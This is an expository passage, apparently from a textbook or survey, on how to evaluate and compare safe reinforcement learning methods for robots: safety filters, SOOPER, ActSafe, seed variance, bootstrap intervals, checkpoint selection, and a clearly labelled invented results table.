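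Batch size also affects the score. In Circle2D, the on-policy methods collected ten episodes per batch and the SAC methods one. Suppose that one episode in 100 has an unsafe spell of 0.8 and the others have 0.1. With one episode per batch, EMCC is 0.17. With ten, nearly a tenth of all batches contain a bad episode, and EMCC is 0.77 for the same behaviour. A fair comparison has to group every method's episodes into batches of the same size. The on-policy methods had low late scores in Circle2D even though their larger batches tend to raise EMCC. In PointCircle1, TRPO-Lagrangian scored 0.58 in the last third and SAC with a multiplier only 0.21, although SAC had twice the cost rate. Batch size may explain part of this difference, since TRPO-Lagrangian collected 20 episodes per batch.

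Dividing cost by episode length matters when episodes can end early, because otherwise an agent that keeps falling over can look safe. A Hopper that exceeds its speed threshold for 17 steps and falls at step 20 has a cost of only 17, but its fraction is 0.85. The undivided cost is still the right measure of total harm, since 17 unsafe steps are better than 500.

### Safety filters

Safety filters, like the safety layers in *GUARD* and the corrections in *CAPSULE*, replace unsafe actions before the robot carries them out. A crash can become unavoidable before the robot touches anything. Suppose a robot moves towards a wall at 2 metres per second and can only brake, at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 1 metre to stop, so it will crash if it is 0.8 metres from the wall. A filter therefore has to keep the robot in states from which it can stay safe forever.

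*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh et al., 2025) proves that filtering doesn't limit how well an agent can eventually perform if the filter blocks every action that leaves the safe set and no others. The proof also assumes that every episode starts inside the set, that rewards are bounded and that the environment's rules don't change.

A single decision illustrates the idea behind the proof. Suppose accelerating is worth 5 but unsafe, coasting is worth 3 and braking is worth 1. The filter replaces accelerating with braking, so the three choices are now worth 1, 3 and 1. The best choice is now coasting, which is also the best safe choice. The same is true in every state, so the best policy in the filtered environment earns as much as the best policy that never fails. If the filter were too cautious and also blocked coasting, the best choice would be worth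 only 1.

The theorem applies only to the end of training, so it does not guarantee that a filtered agent learns quickly. It also compares the agent only with policies that are never unsafe. A policy allowed up to 25 unsafe steps may earn more reward, because it can take some unsafe shortcuts.

The filters in the experiments were approximations. Oh and colleagues first trained a fallback policy to keep the robot safe and a network to estimate how safe each state is. One filter applied a threshold to the network's estimate. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the robot could come to a near standstill. When it rejected an action, the robot followed the fallback policy instead.

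They tested both filters on Safety-Gymnasium's Car robot with five seeds, using SAC to learn the task. The baselines were CPO and SAC without a filter. In the Goal task, the robot had to avoid four pillars and a surrounding wall. In Circle, it had to avoid only the wall. The goal and the obstacles never moved, unlike in the standard Goal task.

The simulation-based filter had zero violations in both tasks. The threshold filter had some, but fewer than either baseline. Both filtered agents matched or exceeded the baselines' returns, and in Circle the simulation-based filter sped up learning, probably because the robot wasted less time near the wall.

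Comparing SAC with and without a filter is informative because the learning algorithm is the same. The comparison with CPO is much weaker. Oh and colleagues counted violations over 100,000 steps in Goal and 150,000 in Circle. With the usual batches of 30,000 steps, CPO gets only three to five updates in that time. When they trained CPO to convergence, it caught up in Goal but still trailed the best filtered agent in Circle. The appendix also lists two layers of 64 units for CPO and two layers of 256 for the SAC policies, although they write that all methods had the same model capacity.

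The zero also leaves out any collisions during preparation. The fallback policy trained for 2 million steps, 13 to 20 times as long as the task policy, and presumably had many collisions while it learned what to avoid. The filter could also use a simulator to predict what would happen, and the test took place in simulation, so its predictions would be less accurate on a real robot. However, one filter can serve any number of tasks as long as the robot and the dangers stay the same, so the preparation doesn't have to be repeated for each task.

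### Cautious starting policies

Some robots already have a policy that is safe but mediocre, perhaps from a simulator or from recorded data. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use it as a fallback while the robot learns something better. Their method, SOOPER, tracks the cost so far in each episode and lets the new policy act only if

> cost so far + predicted cost of this action and then following the old policy < d

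The prediction comes from several neural networks that model how the robot moves, and the program raises the prediction where the networks disagree. Ignoring discounting, suppose d = 25, the robot has accumulated a cost of 12, and the networks predict another 8. If the allowance for disagreement is 3, the total is 23 and the new policy may act. If the allowance is 6, the total is 26 and the old policy takes over. As the robot collects data, the networks agree more closely, the allowance shrinks, and the program can permit actions it previously rejected.

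The new policy trains inside the learned model. A simulated episode ends when the old policy would take over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward the old policy would have earned from there. It therefore learns to avoid a takeover only when it can do better itself. A bonus for entering uncertain states encourages it to collect data that makes the model more accurate.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode of training. The guarantee requires a safe starting policy, smooth dynamics and a model whose uncertainty estimates cover its actual errors. Because the limit applies to the expected cost, the actual cost of a single episode can still exceed it.

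One study compared SOOPER with three other methods: SAILR, which also switches to a backup policy; CRPO, a constrained method without guarantees during learning; and a Lagrangian method. All four started from the same policy and used the same model-based design. On five simulated tasks where the robot's dynamics differed from those in pretraining, only SOOPER stayed within the safety limit throughout training on every task. Its reward also roughly matched or exceeded that of any other method that stayed within the limit. In PointGoal1, with a starting policy trained on 2 million recorded steps, SOOPER earned the most reward while staying within the limit.

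Wendl and colleagues judged safety by the largest average cost at any point in training, with each average usually taken over 128 episodes. This measure is steadier than the largest excess in a single episode, but averaging can hide an episode with a very high cost.

They also trained a real remote-controlled race car to drive around three tyres to a goal, starting with a policy from a simulator. Over five seeds, the average cost stayed within the limit and the reward roughly doubled. This is valuable evidence because a model never exactly matches the physics of a real car, but the car had only one fixed course to learn.

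### ActSafe

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety from the first step is unrealistic without any prior knowledge. Its method therefore starts with a set of policies known to be safe and enlarges it, while learning a model of the robot's movement. In the first phase, the method ignores the task. It considers only policies whose cost meets the limit even under the most pessimistic plausible model, and picks the one that leads to the states where the model is least certain. The new data reduce the uncertainty, so more policies qualify as safe. In the second phase, the method looks for the qualifying policy with the most reward.

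The first phase matters because the best policy may lie outside the initial safe set, and an agent that only pursues reward may never collect the data needed to show that this policy is safe. The proof by As and colleagues shows that, with high probability, every episode's policy meets the limit and the final policy is close to the best one reachable by expanding the safe set. A better policy may remain unreachable if it is too different from the known safe ones. The number of episodes in the proof also grows with at least the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by at least 64. The result is therefore only of theoretical interest for episodes of 1,000 steps.

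ActSafe took no unsafe steps while exploring on two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. The same method without pessimism took some unsafe steps, but it later earned more reward.

In the Safety Gym tests, As et al. used the Point robot with camera images and ten seeds. They replaced the initial safe set with a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which unsafe behaviour had no penalty. If the robot is unsafe on 5 percent of those steps, the warm-up contains 10,000 unsafe steps, the same number as 400 episodes that each reach a limit of 25. These tests therefore measure safety only after the supervised warm-up.

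After the warm-up, ActSafe violated the limit much less than CPO and two model-based methods, LAMBDA and BSRP-Lag, but earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. Every method had the same warm-up, which is fairer than giving it to ActSafe alone. But model-based methods can keep using the data from those 200,000 steps, while CPO discards it after about seven updates, so comparing ActSafe with LAMBDA and BSRP-Lag is more informative.

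### Prior knowledge and fair baselines

All three approaches need something that PPO-Lagrangian doesn't:

| Method | What it assumes | Where that came from in the tests | Did the baselines have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety filter | A start in the safe set and a reliable filter | 2 million steps of separate training, plus a simulator for the stricter filter | No |
| SOOPER | A safe policy and a model that knows its own errors | A simulator or 2 million recorded steps | Yes |
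| ActSafe | Some safe policies and a model that knows its own errors | 200,000 warm-up steps | Yes, the same warm-up |

As with *CAPSULE*, a comparison with PPO-Lagrangian trained from random weights can show how much harm prior knowledge prevents, but not which learning method is better. For a fair test, PPO-Lagrangian should start from the same safe policy or the same warm-up data. It can also train inside a safety filter without changes, because the filter acts as part of the environment.

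If training starts from a safe policy but the multiplier starts at zero, the first updates optimize only reward and may make the policy less safe. The tester should therefore pretrain the multiplier and the cost critic along with the policy. Even then, PPO-Lagrangian may not stay safe. In tests by Wendl and colleagues, the Lagrangian method started from the same policy as SOOPER but did not stay within the limit on every task, which suggests that SOOPER's fallback rule adds safety beyond what the starting policy provides.

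Whether to count unsafe steps from the preparation depends on where they happened. Unsafe steps in a simulator hurt nobody, so it is reasonable to leave them out when the rest of the training is on a real robot. But PPO-Lagrangian should then get the same amount of time in the simulator, since few people would train a real robot from random weights when a simulator is available. Unsafe steps on a real robot belong in the total. If unconstrained PPO had recorded the 2 million PointGoal1 steps, at 48 unsafe steps per episode, about 96,000 of them would be unsafe. SOOPER would still have a lower total than the run with 250,000 unsafe steps if its own training added fewer than 154,000.

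The results should also include the starting policy with no further training. That policy is already safe, so further training is worthwhile only if the extra reward justifies the added risk.

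## Running and reporting a fair comparison

The code, random seeds, amount of tuning and choice of test episodes can affect which method looks safest as much as the algorithm does. Fixing these before training prevents testers from choosing them later, even accidentally, to favour a preferred method.

### The procedure in order

1. Choose the cost limit d, the tail share ε and the rule for calling a policy safe.
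2. Choose the baselines, and give every method the same environment version and the same number of training steps.
3. Tune every method on the same budget.
4. Train the final policies with seeds that played no part in the tuning.
5. Freeze each policy, so that it no longer learns.
6. Run every frozen policy on fresh episodes.
7. Report all the runs, including the failed ones.

The tail share belongs in step 1 because changing it can change the result. Policy B, the earlier example with one disastrous episode in ten, fails a VaR limit of 25 at ε = 0.05 but meets it at ε = 0.10.

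Training length can matter just as much. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) introduced a GPU benchmark with navigation and speed tasks and trained every method for 500 million steps, 50 times the usual length for Safety Gym's Point and Car. A method that learns slowly could rank last at 10 million steps and first at 500 million. The paper reports training up to 200 times faster than on comparable CPU benchmarks, which makes long runs, more seeds and wider tuning practical.

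The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that a new safe method is expected to have fewer violations than unconstrained PPO, so beating PPO on safety proves little. It advises choosing baselines that match the claim. It also argues that tuning is fair if every method has a comparable chance to do well, even if their settings differ. The new method's tuning budget should include the trials its inventors ran while developing it, which are easy to leave out.

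Tuning should also put safety before reward. When Tangri and Calliess tuned CVaR-PPO, they ranked the settings by how well they kept to the limit and used reward only to break ties. Their search used two to five seeds per setting. Because the best of twelve settings on two seeds ranks first partly by luck, they reran the leading candidates with 30 seeds before choosing.

Fresh episodes need new starting conditions, which a new random seed doesn't always provide. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tested driving policies on 50 episodes with fixed seeds and fixed traffic, starting a new copy of the simulator each time. The seeds selected scenarios from the training pool, so the scores measure performance on familiar roads. In Safety Gym's navigation tasks, a new seed does give a new layout. Testing every method on the same new seeds also makes the comparison more precise, because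 all the methods then face the same crowded layouts.

### The same algorithm in different code

Ji and colleagues compared their library, SafePO, with two others. Safety Starter Agents is OpenAI's code for the original Safety Gym experiments, and RL-Safety-Algorithms comes from Gronauer, who built Bullet-Safety-Gym. Each cell gives the return relative to PPO, then the cost divided by the limit of 25.

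| Task | Method | SafePO | Safety Starter Agents | RL-Safety-Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 0.47, 1.50 | 0.66, 0.77 | not tested |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.72, 0.91 | 0.65, 0.94 | 0.33, 0.72 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 0.78, 1.10 | 0.81, 1.99 | 0.28, 2.05 |
| Humanoid velocity | PPO-Lagrangian | 0.72, 0.76 | 0.07, 0.09 | not tested |
| Humanoid velocity | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.72, 2.38 | 0.05, 0.01 | 0.71, 0.79 |
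| Humanoid velocity | CPO | 0.71, 0.01 | 0.05, 0.19 | 0.36, 0.83 |

In PointGoal1, PPO-Lagrangian exceeds the limit by half in SafePO, but in Safety Starter Agents it is 23 percent below the limit and has a higher return. Someone using SafePO would conclude that TRPO-Lagrangian is clearly better in PointGoal1, while someone using Safety Starter Agents would find the two algorithms about equal. In three of the ten environments compared, whether PPO-Lagrangian meets the limit depends on which of these two libraries is used.

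The choice of library can affect return more than the choice of algorithm. CPO's return in PointGoal1 ranges from 0.28 to 0.81 across the three libraries. Within SafePO, the returns of the four algorithms compared range only from 0.47 to 0.78.

The results come from ten evaluation rounds, so chance explains some of these differences. Chance is unlikely to explain the Humanoid results in Safety Starter Agents, where all three algorithms got almost no return. CPO and the Lagrangian methods handle cost differently, so the cause is probably something they share, such as how the code sets up the network or scales its inputs. TRPO-Lagrangian's 2.38 on Humanoid is the largest violation in Ji and colleagues' velocity results, but the RL-Safety-Algorithms version gets almost the same return without a violation. The violation may reflect the code or an unlucky run more than the method.

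Ji and colleagues present these numbers as a check that SafePO is correct. Higher scores can't prove that, because an implementation can score higher than the original precisely because it differs from it. It is safest to run every method in one library, report its version, and check the baselines against published results from the same library.

### Seeds and episodes

Suppose the cost limit is 25, and ten training runs of one method produce five policies with an average cost of 5 and five with an average cost of 45. The overall average is 25, which meets the limit, but half of the policies violate it. The report should therefore include the share of seeds that produced a policy within the limit, here 5 out of 10.

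Real results show the same problem. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, trained small teams of agents that each control some joints of one robot. Their method, CA-MAMBA, trains mostly in a learned model of the robot. In one HalfCheetah test with a cost limit of 25, a version of the method averaged 19.1, yet one of its three runs exceeded the limit. In another test with a limit of 5, a different version averaged 29.1, although two of its three runs met the limit.

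A perfect score on a few seeds is weak evidence. If ten out of ten seeds produce safe policies, the tester can claim with 95 percent confidence only that at least 74 percent of training runs produce a safe policy, because 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. With three out of three, the figure is 37 percent.

Variation between seeds is separate from variation between episodes, and testing for longer reduces only the latter. Suppose the average cost varies between policies with a standard deviation of 20, and the cost of one policy varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 30. For S seeds and N episodes per seed, the standard error of the overall average is

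> √(20²/S + 30²/(S·N))

With 10 seeds and 100 episodes each, the standard error is 6.4. Treating the 1,000 episodes as independent would give 1.1 and make the result look almost six times as precise as it is. With a million episodes per seed, the standard error would still be 6.3. Spreading the 1,000 episodes over 40 seeds would reduce it to 3.3, but 25 episodes per policy are too few to measure each policy's tail.

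The usual 95 percent confidence interval for an average, based on Student's t-distribution, is the average plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation across seeds. The multiple is 2.48 for three seeds, 1.24 for five, 0.72 for ten and 0.37 for thirty. Tomilin and colleagues also found that the intervals in their runs narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that. They used ten seeds and tested each final policy on 128 episodes.

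Shmueli and Shperberg's results also show how much averages over three seeds can vary. When the weight on cost is fixed, the cost limit does not affect training, so four of their sets of three HalfCheetah runs had identical training settings. The average returns for these sets were 1,905, 1,954, 1,985 and 2,282. If a new method beat a baseline by 20 percent on three seeds, the whole gain could be due to chance.

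Recording the seed doesn't guarantee that anyone can repeat a run. Shmueli and Shperberg disclose that their seed numbers only labelled the runs and were never passed to the random number generators. The three runs were still independent, but nobody can reproduce one exactly. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* warns that reruns of its racing task with identical settings can diverge substantially. Saving the trained policies lets others repeat the evaluation even when they can't repeat the training.

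### Interquartile means and bootstrap intervals

Choosing the method with the higher average is unreliable when there are few runs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that on a benchmark of Atari games, with five runs per game, comparing averages alone makes a useless change look beneficial about half the time. We should expect this, because two equally good methods rarely have exactly the same average.

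*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) recommends reporting the interquartile mean (IQM), which drops the lowest and highest quarter of runs and averages the rest, usually over all tasks and seeds together. The IQM is less sensitive to a single extreme run than the ordinary mean, and it needs fewer runs than the median for the same precision.

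The other tool is the bootstrap interval, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the existing runs:

1. For each task, draw as many runs as there were originally, with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the statistic, such as the IQM, from the resampled runs.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

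Drawing seeds separately for each task makes the bootstrap stratified. To also include variation between episodes, it can draw seeds first and then episodes from each chosen seed.

Agarwal and colleagues warn that the intervals are too narrow with three runs, and that the method is less useful for a single task with few runs. When three runs are resampled, the lowest run is drawn all three times in 1 of 27 resamples, or 3.7 percent, and so is the highest. Both shares exceed the 2.5 percent that a 95 percent interval cuts off at each end, so the interval for the mean is the range from the lowest run to the highest. If each run is equally likely to fall above or below the true value, that range contains it only 75 percent of the time.

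*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap as the default because it doesn't assume a particular distribution, but it generally needs more data to give a tight interval. When the scores are close to normally distributed, a Student's t interval makes better use of a small sample.

Both tools are risky for measuring safety. If eight policies have an average cost of 10 and two have an average cost of 200, the IQM is 10 because it drops the two high-cost policies, which a safety test is meant to find. The ordinary mean is 48, which at least shows that something is wrong. An IQM is reasonable for returns, but for costs a report should give the mean, the worst seed and the share of safe seeds.

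The bootstrap can't produce an event that never occurred in the sample. After 100 episodes without a violation, every resample is free of violations too, so the interval for the violation probability runs from 0 to 0. The exact method for counts gives an upper limit of 3 percent. A bootstrap interval for CVaR has the same defect, because it can't extend above the highest cost observed.

A performance profile shows the scores of all runs. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) describes it as a form of cumulative distribution, which here means plotting the share of runs above each possible score. If the score is each policy's average cost, the curve's height at the cost limit d is the share of policies that exceed the limit.

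### Choices that change the verdict

**Last or best checkpoint.** A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved during training, and the choice of checkpoint can change whether a method meets the cost limit. With a limit of 25, CA-MAMBA's average cost on Ant, split between two agents, was 83 after 800,000 steps and 17 after 1 million. On HalfCheetah it was 38 after 800,000 steps, 4 after 900,000 and 17 after 1 million. The method met the limit in all three of its robot tasks at the last checkpoint, but it would have failed two at 800,000 steps. Each figure is noisy because it covers only the last 5,000 steps of each run, or about five episodes.

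Some of this movement is chance and some is real change in the policy. Tangri and Calliess separate the two by dividing the second half of training into 12 blocks and measuring the violation probability in each. They subtract the variance expected from chance, p(1 − p)/n for violation probability p and n episodes per block, from the variance between blocks, and take the square root of the result. If p is 2 percent and a block has 250 episodes, chance alone gives a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points. If the blocks actually vary by 1.5 points, changes in the policy account for 1.2 points, since √(1.5² − 0.9²) = 1.2. In their PointGoal task, this measure was 0.6 points for Canary and 3.1 for CPO with the indicator constraint. CPO's average violation probability was 6 percent, so stopping a little earlier or later could easily have given 3 or 9 percent.

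Choosing the best checkpoint is fair if the tester then tests it on new episodes. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true average cost of 30, and the tester measures each on ten episodes with a standard error of 9.5. The lowest of the 20 measurements will be about 12 on average, so an unsafe policy appears well within the limit of 25.

The report should state whether the test used sampled actions or the policy's mean actions, because the choice can change the measured cost. Suppose a HalfCheetah runs at a steady 3.10 metres per second when it always takes the mean action, and sampling makes its speed vary around that value with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the threshold is 3.21, the cost with mean actions is 0. With sampled actions, the robot exceeds the threshold on about 14 percent of steps, which gives a cost near 140 over a 1,000-step episode.

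Testing at least one strict and one loose cost limit shows whether a ranking depends on the conventional limit of 25. At 25, CA-MAMBA looked better than its rivals after 1 million steps because it earned far more reward within the limit. Shmueli and Shperberg also tried limits of 0.2, 1 and 5 on the three tasks, and CA-MAMBA met none of them with the same settings. MAPPO-Lagrangian, the multi-agent version of PPO-Lagrangian, met all three after 10 million steps. Testing a strict limit takes more episodes, because an average cost of 0.2 over three runs of five episodes each is only three unsafe steps in total.

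**Discarded outliers.** OmniSafe's case study plots costs from five seeds after removing points more than three standard deviations from the mean. This makes the plots easier to read, but it can delete the whole tail. For example, the earlier policy has a cost of 30 in 98 percent of episodes and 90 in the rest. The filter removes everything above about 56, three standard deviations above the mean, so the remaining episodes all have a cost of 30 and the CVaR at ε = 0.02 falls from 90 to 30. For any policy with only two possible costs, the filter removes the higher one whenever it occurs in fewer than 10 percent of episodes. Episodes should not be dropped from a safety measure for being extreme. They can be dropped because the simulator crashed, if the report gives the number affected.

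### Agents that are safe because they barely move

In a velocity task, a robot that hasn't learned to run can't break the speed limit. Shmueli and Shperberg met this problem when they compared CA-MAMBA with MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO, the multi-agent version of CPO. They read the baselines' results from the same runs at two points, with a limit of 25:

| Task | Method | Return at 1 million steps | Cost | Return at 10 million steps | Cost |
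|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, two agents | MACPO | 268 | 0.2 | 798 | 10.5 |
| Ant, two agents | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 439 | 0.1 | 1,580 | 1.4 |
| Ant, four agents | MACPO | 374 | 0.3 | 1,287 | 23.6 |
| Ant, four agents | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 562 | 0.3 | 1,866 | 0.1 |
| HalfCheetah, two agents | MACPO | 207 | 0.0 | 1,374 | 22.0 |
| HalfCheetah, two agents | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 791 | 0.2 | 1,141 | 0.0 |

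At 1 million steps, CA-MAMBA had returns of 1,836, 1,574 and 2,527, and costs of 17.4, 0.5 and 16.6. The baselines look safer on cost alone because their costs are near zero. Shmueli and Shperberg attribute these low costs to "an undeveloped gait" and compare the methods on return, since all of them meet the cost limit.

MACPO's later results support this explanation. Its costs rose to between 10 and 24 as its robots learned to run, so the early zeros did not predict how the trained policy would behave. A HalfCheetah return of 207 also implies an average speed below 1 metre per second, far under the threshold of 3.227, because the return is roughly the forward speed summed over 1,000 steps, minus a small penalty for motor effort.

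MAPPO-Lagrangian's return on the Ant tasks, by contrast, more than tripled while its cost stayed close to zero, so it did learn to run within the limit. But at 1 million steps, its cost looked just like MACPO's. A low cost early in training doesn't show whether an agent will respect the limit or just hasn't come near it yet. CA-MAMBA, for example, had zero cost on both Ant tasks after 100,000 steps but later exceeded the limit on one of them.

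The most informative check is again to train without the constraint, this time with the same learner and number of steps. If the cost is also near zero in that run, the constraint has not been tested yet. CA-MAMBA passes this check on HalfCheetah, where versions that ignored cost ended with average costs of 400 and 474 after 1 million steps. The equivalent test for the baselines would be to run unconstrained multi-agent PPO for 1 million steps.

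Two easier checks use data the tester already has. The first compares a direct measure of the task, such as average speed or the number of goals reached, with the score of a robot that stands still. The second uses the plot of the multiplier, already used to spot a badly tuned baseline, to see whether the penalty had any influence.

### A sample results table

All the numbers in this table are invented. They describe PointGoal1 after 10 million training steps, with ten seeds per method, a limit of d = 25 and a maximum violation probability of ε = 0.05. The tester ran each final policy for 200 fresh episodes with sampled actions. A seed counts as safe if at most 4 of its 200 episodes exceed the limit, which shows with 95 percent confidence that its violation probability is at most 5 percent. The other columns are averages over the ten seeds, with a 95 percent interval for the return.

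| Method | Return | Mean cost | Violation probability | VaR | CVaR | Cost rate | Safe seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 26.1 ± 0.9 | 49.8 | 74% | 118 | 141 | 0.055 | 0/10 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 15.2 ± 2.1 | 24.1 | 38% | 71 | 92 | 0.027 | 0/10 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, trained with a limit of 8 | 11.0 ± 1.5 | 7.6 | 6.1% | 27 | 38 | 0.012 | 3/10 |
| Method A | 11.4 ± 1.3 | 6.9 | 1.2% | 19 | 24 | 0.016 | 9/10 |
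| Method B | 16.0 ± 2.4 | 25.0 | 41% | 60 | 73 | 0.029 | 5/10 |
| Method C | 0.6 ± 0.3 | 0.3 | 0% | 0 | 6 | 0.002 | 10/10 |

The PPO results show that the task is learnable. They also show that the constraint matters, because an agent that ignores cost exceeds the limit in three out of four episodes.

PPO-Lagrangian keeps its mean cost just under 25, as designed, but 38 percent of its episodes exceed 25 and no seed meets the requirement. Its cost rate is slightly above 0.025 because early policies were less safe than the final ones.

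Training PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 8 removes most of the violations and reduces the return by about a quarter. The average violation probability is only slightly above 5 percent, but seven of the ten policies fail the test. Because the test is strict, some of those seven may have a true probability below 5 percent. Running more episodes would show whether they do.

Method A is the only method that earns a useful return and usually meets the requirement. Its return is indistinguishable from that of PPO-Lagrangian with the stricter limit, but it has fewer high-cost episodes. However, it took 160,000 unsafe steps during training, compared with 120,000 for PPO-Lagrangian. Nine safe seeds out of ten give 95 percent confidence that at least 61 percent of training runs succeed.

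Method B has almost the same averages as PPO-Lagrangian, but half of its policies are safe. A user who can train several times could test each policy and keep a safe one. The return of 16.0 is an average over safe and unsafe policies, so the report should also give the average return of the five safe ones.

Method C has the best result in every safety column but earns 2 percent of PPO's return. Its low cost rate suggests that it rarely came near a hazard, even early in training. Before calling it safe, the tester should count how many goals the robot reaches.
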